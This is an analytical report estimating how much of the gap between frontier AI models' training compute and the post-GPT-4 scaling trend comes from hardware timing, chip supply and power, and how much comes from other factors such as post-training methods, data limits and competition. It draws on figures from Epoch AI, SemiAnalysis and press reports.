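In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to add about 600 MW to the Abilene site, and reports differ on whether Rubin was the reason. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that OpenAI wanted clusters of newer Nvidia chips instead, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Walking Away From Expanding Its Stargate Data Center With Oracle*. The Decoder reported that the extra power was at least a year away and that OpenAI planned to buy Rubin for a different data centre. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributed the decision to drawn-out financing talks and OpenAI's changing needs. On the record, OpenAI's Sachin Katti wrote only that the company had chosen "to put that additional capacity in other locations" (TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*).

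The arrival of Rubin explains why OpenAI wouldn't want Blackwell chips in buildings that wouldn't have power until 2027, but not why it gave up the buildings, which it could presumably have filled with Rubin. By October, Microsoft was expected to lease the additional capacity, according to TechRadar's *Massive 1.5 million sq ft data center campus planned for West Texas*. Financing, or a site that could have power sooner, better explains why OpenAI gave up the buildings. Either way, OpenAI gave up no computing time to get the newer chip, because neither generation could have run there before about March 2027.

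OpenAI was building on both generations. It kept the Blackwell buildings at Abilene, and The Next Web reported that it planned to deploy Rubin at scale in the third quarter of 2026. None of its public statements describes a run held back for Rubin. (OpenAI did pause some training in August and September 2026, but for safety reasons, so those pauses are not evidence about hardware.)

SpaceX, which now runs the Memphis clusters that xAI built, went much further with Blackwell. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, quotes a post from 25 September 2026 in which Musk said the newer site, Colossus 2, had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. At SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.87 kW for each GB200 GPU, these chips drew about 1 GW, the point at which Nesov had expected Blackwell purchases to stop. Musk expected another 440,000 GB300s by November and, with luck, 220,000 more by late December. Together, these additions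 would more than double the September total, all after Rubin had started shipping. SpaceX also leases part of its capacity to other companies, so its purchases don't indicate the size of its own training runs.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 is stronger evidence that getting computing power immediately was worth more than waiting for better chips. Heffernan reports that Anthropic rents all of this older cluster, mostly H100s, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. For about 220,000 chips, that is nearly $7.80 per chip-hour, more than four times SemiAnalysis's retail price for an H100. The figure is second-hand, and the contract may cover more than chips. But if the figure is even roughly right, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay well above the listed price for a chip that Nvidia had announced four years earlier.

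## How much of the gap after GPT-4 hardware timing explains

By the end of 2024, at least one company had a cluster big enough for a training run on the 5×-a-year compute trend through GPT-4, but most of the best models stayed far below it. The table compares what the largest cluster of each year could have produced with what developers released. It stops at 2025 because nobody has published a reliable compute estimate for a closed frontier model from 2026.

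| Year | Largest training cluster of known size | FLOP from 100 days on it | Largest run among the year's models | Best-performing models | Trend at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 24,000 A100s | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵; GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s, from September | 3.4 × 10²⁶ (BF16), 6.0 × 10²⁶ (FP8) | GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ each | GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
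| 2025 | equivalent of 500,000 H100s, at year end | 1.7 × 10²⁷ (BF16) | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | mostly under 6.3 × 10²⁵; Claude Opus 4 perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

Most of the model estimates come from Epoch AI. The 2025 cluster is Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Anthropic had chips with a combined peak speed equal to about 500,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total for that site assumes 40% utilisation and that every chip could work on one run, which nobody has confirmed. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta gives a similar figure, about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

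The largest clusters were close to the trend at the end of both 2024 and 2025, but models come out months after the clusters that train them start running. xAI released Grok 3 almost six months after switching on its Memphis cluster, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about nine months after it began training the model. Most models released in 2024 therefore had to be trained on clusters from late 2023 and early 2024, which were about a quarter of the size.

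The largest models, Grok 3 and perhaps GPT-4.5, caught up with the trend in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was about as early as possible with the first 100,000-chip clusters. The best-performing models did not catch up, and hardware is only one of several possible reasons.

### Cheaper ways to improve a model

The best-supported alternative is that developers found cheaper ways to get a better model. Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the reasoning methods that researchers developed around September 2024, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match GPT-4.5's performance. Tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining, and it would have cost an extra $4 million instead of an extra $400 million.

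The size of the saving varies between benchmarks and, more importantly, it came too late to explain the whole gap. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all came out before September 2024, and none used much more compute than GPT-4.

Other improvements may explain that earlier period. The blogger tmychow argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that models such as GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. tmychow credits better data late in training, synthetic examples of good answers, and feedback from people and other models. The sizes are outside estimates, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published them.

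The savings from reasoning methods were also temporary. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it would then take a large amount of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two years. If models were small in 2025 mainly because post-training took little compute, training runs should have started growing again in 2026.

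### What else the chips were doing

A developer can also own enough chips for a huge run but need them for other work. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He said a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. The same article says training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would take 800,000 H100s.

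Most of the difference between those two numbers comes from different assumptions about the size of the run and the number format. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute takes 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which requires about 800,000 H100s for 95 days in BF16 at GPT-4's utilisation. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 380,000 under the same conditions. Training in FP8 at the same utilisation halves that to 190,000.

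You thought tying up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". The company needed them to serve customers, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute, and to run experiments.

OpenAI later disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which allows a check on his argument. From those figures, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An on-trend model for the end of 2024 would have needed about 111,000 H100s for 100 days. To leave four or five months for post-training and testing, the run would have had to start around the end of April. If OpenAI's stock grew at a constant percentage rate through the year, it had about 160,000 H100-equivalents by then, and the run would have occupied about 70% of them.

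For an on-trend model at the end of 2025, the same calculation gives 86%. OpenAI's chip stock was growing about 4× a year, slower than the trend. GPT-4.5 needed about 63,000 chips, a little under 40% of what the company had in mid-May 2024. That was already a major commitment, and an on-trend run would have been nearly twice as large.

Money was less of an obstacle. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, an on-trend run of 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $530 million. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all the final runs behind its released models, out of roughly $5 billion for research compute. OpenAI could have bought nearly one on-trend run with that money if it had been willing to train little else.

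The small share of research compute that OpenAI spent on final runs doesn't suggest that it was waiting for better chips. Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's research compute budget and about 12% of Z.ai's, compared with 10% of OpenAI's. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies whose research budgets are a small fraction of OpenAI's. It seems to be normal for a company to spend most of its research compute on experiments, whatever chips it has.

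### Data and disappointing results

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article from late 2024, summarised press reports that developers were running short of good web text they hadn't already used. The reports were based on unnamed staff at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI had tried pretraining Orion (GPT-4.5) partly on synthetic text, and staff said this made it too similar to earlier models.

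In the April 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's staff similarly said that research up to GPT-4 had mostly been limited by compute, but that for some aspects of the data the team was now "much more data bound" (quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the recording). Deciphr AI's summary has a stronger version, that OpenAI was no longer compute-constrained on the best models it could produce. Data is therefore a credible limit on runs larger than GPT-4.5, but it's a poor explanation for GPT-4o, which used about a fifth of the compute planned for GPT-4.5.

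The same late-2024 article reported disappointing returns from scale. According to OpenAI staff, Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was also falling short of expectations, and Anthropic's planned Claude 3.5 Opus had been delayed because it wasn't good enough for its size and cost.

The comparison with GPT-3 is somewhat unfair to Orion (GPT-4.5). In the recorded discussion, OpenAI's staff described each whole number in the GPT series as a 100-fold increase in compute, and GPT-4.5 was a tenfold increase. That is half as far on a logarithmic scale, so its improvement should have been smaller. The tmychow post compares GPT-4.5 with the pretraining trend and finds it on track or slightly ahead.

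Both accounts can be right. A model can improve as much as the trend predicts and still be a bad product if a competitor gets the same improvement from cheaper post-training. You thought that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster". If so, OpenAI had a good reason not to build another very large model straight away, even with the chips available.

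### Google, which has its own chips

If a shortage of Nvidia chips held everyone else back, Google should have scaled up sooner on its TPUs, and at first it did. Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 2.4 times GPT-4's compute in December 2023, when the trend was 3.2 times, so Google was only about two months behind the trend. As far as anyone can estimate, OpenAI's released models stayed below twice GPT-4's compute until GPT-4.5 came out fourteen months later.

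Google gained little from Gemini Ultra's extra compute. Patel and Nishball grouped it with Meta's Llama 3 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron 340B, which they said used about as much compute as GPT-4 or more but gained no new capabilities because their architecture was inferior. So even in the first half of 2024, a somewhat larger run didn't reliably produce a better model.

Google's next models after Gemini Ultra don't seem to have used more training compute. Epoch AI estimates 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a third of Ultra's total, though it inferred the number from benchmark scores. For Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, it says only that they probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-4.5 among the largest models of the time and says that developers trained both across several clusters. If that's right,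 Google made its next big increase in early 2025, at about the same time as OpenAI and xAI.

Google probably had suitable sites before then. SemiAnalysis described a campus at Council Bluffs, Iowa, with close to 300 MW for computing equipment on its western side alone, twice what 100,000 H100s need. But much of that power went to ordinary Google services, and how much was left for training isn't publicly known.

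Google also had to wait for faster chips and for power, although having its own chips let it avoid the queue for H100s in 2023. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, point out that the Trillium TPU came close to the H100's speed but arrived two years later. Its successor, Ironwood, became generally available a year after Blackwell. They name power as Google's main bottleneck in 2025, made worse by contracts with outside data-centre companies that could take three years to sign.

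### xAI and the Memphis cluster

xAI scaled up almost as soon as it could. Even if Grok 3's 90-day run began on the day the Memphis cluster opened, only about two and a half months remained for post-training and testing before the release. Grok 3 used 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, and Epoch AI identifies it as the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

xAI's Memphis cluster is the clearest evidence that hardware supply had been limiting the largest runs. Once xAI had a cluster of the right size and little else to do with it, a training run in line with the compute trend followed within six months. The company didn't wait for the GB200, which Nvidia had announced six months before the cluster opened.

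But xAI was unusual because it was trying to catch up and had fewer customers than OpenAI or Google, so a long training run displaced less revenue. With the same cluster, OpenAI might well have used much of it for ChatGPT.

xAI's next model weakens the hardware explanation for 2025. Grok 4 used less than 10% more compute than Grok 3, while the trend roughly doubled in the five months between them. By the end of the year, Epoch AI estimates, the company's two Memphis sites had the equivalent of 550,000 H100s, more than five times the original cluster. Transformer reported that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described xAI's approach as trying "to brute force their way to a result". Other developers watching this had little reason to copy it.

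### GPT-5 after GPT-4.5

A lack of chips can't directly explain why GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already carried out the larger run, and its stock of chips was growing about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI argues that OpenAI first chose to focus on post-training because it gave the larger improvement, then applied it to a smaller model because the methods weren't ready for one as large as GPT-4.5. Every experiment on a model that large takes longer and costs more. OpenAI could have post-trained the smaller model enough to match GPT-4.5's total training compute, but it probably didn't have enough suitable problems and data.

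OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its models at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. According to Transformer, OpenAI could have waited another year for a larger model but had a better one available by the summer with less pretraining. Waiting would have meant losing customers to Anthropic for a year.

Technical failure may also explain part of the gap. Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI's researchers had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed frontier model since GPT-4o, and took this as a sign of how hard such runs are. GPT-4.5 is the obvious counterexample, although OpenAI never deployed it widely for long. OpenAI may have tried another large run in this period and abandoned it, but none of the estimates here can separate out the delay that would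 have caused.

Hardware may still have mattered indirectly. OpenAI's newest hardware, the GB200 racks, was still of little use for large pretraining runs when GPT-5 came out. With working racks in early 2025, OpenAI might have post-trained GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI's argument about experiments also suggests an indirect effect, since a company with more chips can run more experiments on large models.

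### Estimated shares

The shares below are this report's own rough estimates. They are for the best-performing models, because the gap for the largest models had closed by February 2025.

Let *T* be the training compute on trend and *C* the compute of the best-performing models. Let *H* be the largest run that a leading developer could realistically have completed with the hardware of the time. Then

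$$\frac{T}{C} = \frac{T}{H} \times \frac{H}{C}$$

The first factor is the part of the gap that comes from hardware. The second covers everything else, including cheaper methods, other uses for the chips, data and pressure to release. Since the two parts multiply, logarithms divide the gap between them:

$$\text{hardware share} = \frac{\ln(T/H)}{\ln(T/C)}$$

*H* is a matter of judgement, so the next table gives a low and a high value for each date.

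| Date | *T* | *C* | Low *H* | High *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 7.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4 Turbo) | 2.1 × 10²⁵, 100 days on GPT-4's cluster | 5.0 × 10²⁵, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| End of 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4o) | 8.4 × 10²⁵, 100 days on 24,576 H100s | 2.1 × 10²⁶, GPT-4.5's target |
| September 2025 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ (three times GPT-4) | 2.1 × 10²⁶, GPT-4.5's target again | 10²⁷, You's run on at least 200,000 chips |

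The central estimate uses the geometric mean of the low and high values. For the end of 2024 that is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so

$$\frac{\ln(3.8\times10^{26} / 1.3\times10^{26})}{\ln(3.8\times10^{26} / 3.8\times10^{25})} \approx \frac{1.05}{2.3} \approx 0.46$$

One check on the 2025 value is to assume that OpenAI started a new run in January 2025 with the same share of its chips as GPT-4.5 used. That run would have reached about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, not far from the central value of 4.6 × 10²⁶.

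| Date | Gap | Part from hardware | Hardware share (range) | Waiting by choice | Waiting for supply | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 3.5× | 2.3× | 69% (34–100%) | 0–25% | 44–69% | 31% |
| End of 2024 | 10× | 2.9× | 46% (26–66%) | 0–11% | 35–46% | 54% |
| September 2025 | 19× | 2.6× | 32% (5–59%) | 0–9% | 23–32% | 68% |

(The last three columns divide up the central estimate.)

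The part of the gap due to hardware stays between 2.3 and 2.9 times, which is a delay of six to eight months at 5× growth a year. The part due to everything else grew from about 1.5 times at the end of 2023 to more than 7 times in September 2025. In these estimates, the H100 shortage and the search for power delayed developers by roughly half a year early on, which they didn't make up, and nearly all the later widening of the gap had other causes.

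The step model limits how long a developer would choose to wait for new hardware. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100. Even if it had cost no more, a developer with a 100-day run would have finished sooner by waiting for it only if the wait was under 69 days. The trend rises by a factor of 1.36 in 69 days, which is a quarter of the 2023 gap. For the GB200, the longest worthwhile wait is 60 days under the assumptions most favourable to waiting, which is about a tenth of the gap in 2024 and 2025.

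Hardware timing probably explains almost none of the gap after GPT-4. No leading developer has said publicly that it delayed a training run to wait for a later chip, and when the GB200 racks for Phoenix were late, OpenAI reportedly asked for Hopper chips instead.

That limit applies to a single run, but a company buying a whole cluster can reasonably wait longer. The earlier calculation found a seven-month wait reasonable for a four-year cluster. A wait that long corresponds to a factor of 2.6, which could account for nearly all of the hardware part in 2024 and 2025. The arithmetic therefore can't rule out that companies ordered fewer H100s because Blackwell was coming. The evidence against this is that Nvidia said most of its large customers were speeding up Hopper purchases in mid-2024, and OpenAI complained in February 2025 that it was out of GPUs.

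### The assumption that matters most

The next table varies one assumption at a time and gives the resulting hardware share.

| Assumption varied | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 69% | 46% | 32% |
| Largest feasible run *H*, high to low | 34–100% | 26–66% | 5–59% |
| Trend growth, 4× to 6× a year | 64–72% | 34–53% | 16–41% |
| Compute of the best models, 2.2 times lower to 2.2 times higher | 42–100% | 34–69% | 25–44% |

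At every date, the result is most sensitive to the largest feasible run. It is less sensitive to the growth rate, even across the whole of Epoch AI's 90% interval for language models. Epoch AI's separate estimate for frontier models from 2010 to May 2024, 5.3× a year, is well inside that interval. The last row uses the average error that Epoch AI found when it inferred compute from benchmark scores. In 2023 and 2024, this error affects the result nearly as much as *H* does.

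The disagreement over *H* in 2025 is mostly about what counts as a shortage. OpenAI owned enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so on the high value, hardware had almost nothing to do with its decision not to attempt one. But OpenAI was using those chips for customers and experiments and had none to spare. If chips already in use count as unavailable, the low value applies, and hardware explains more than half of the gap.
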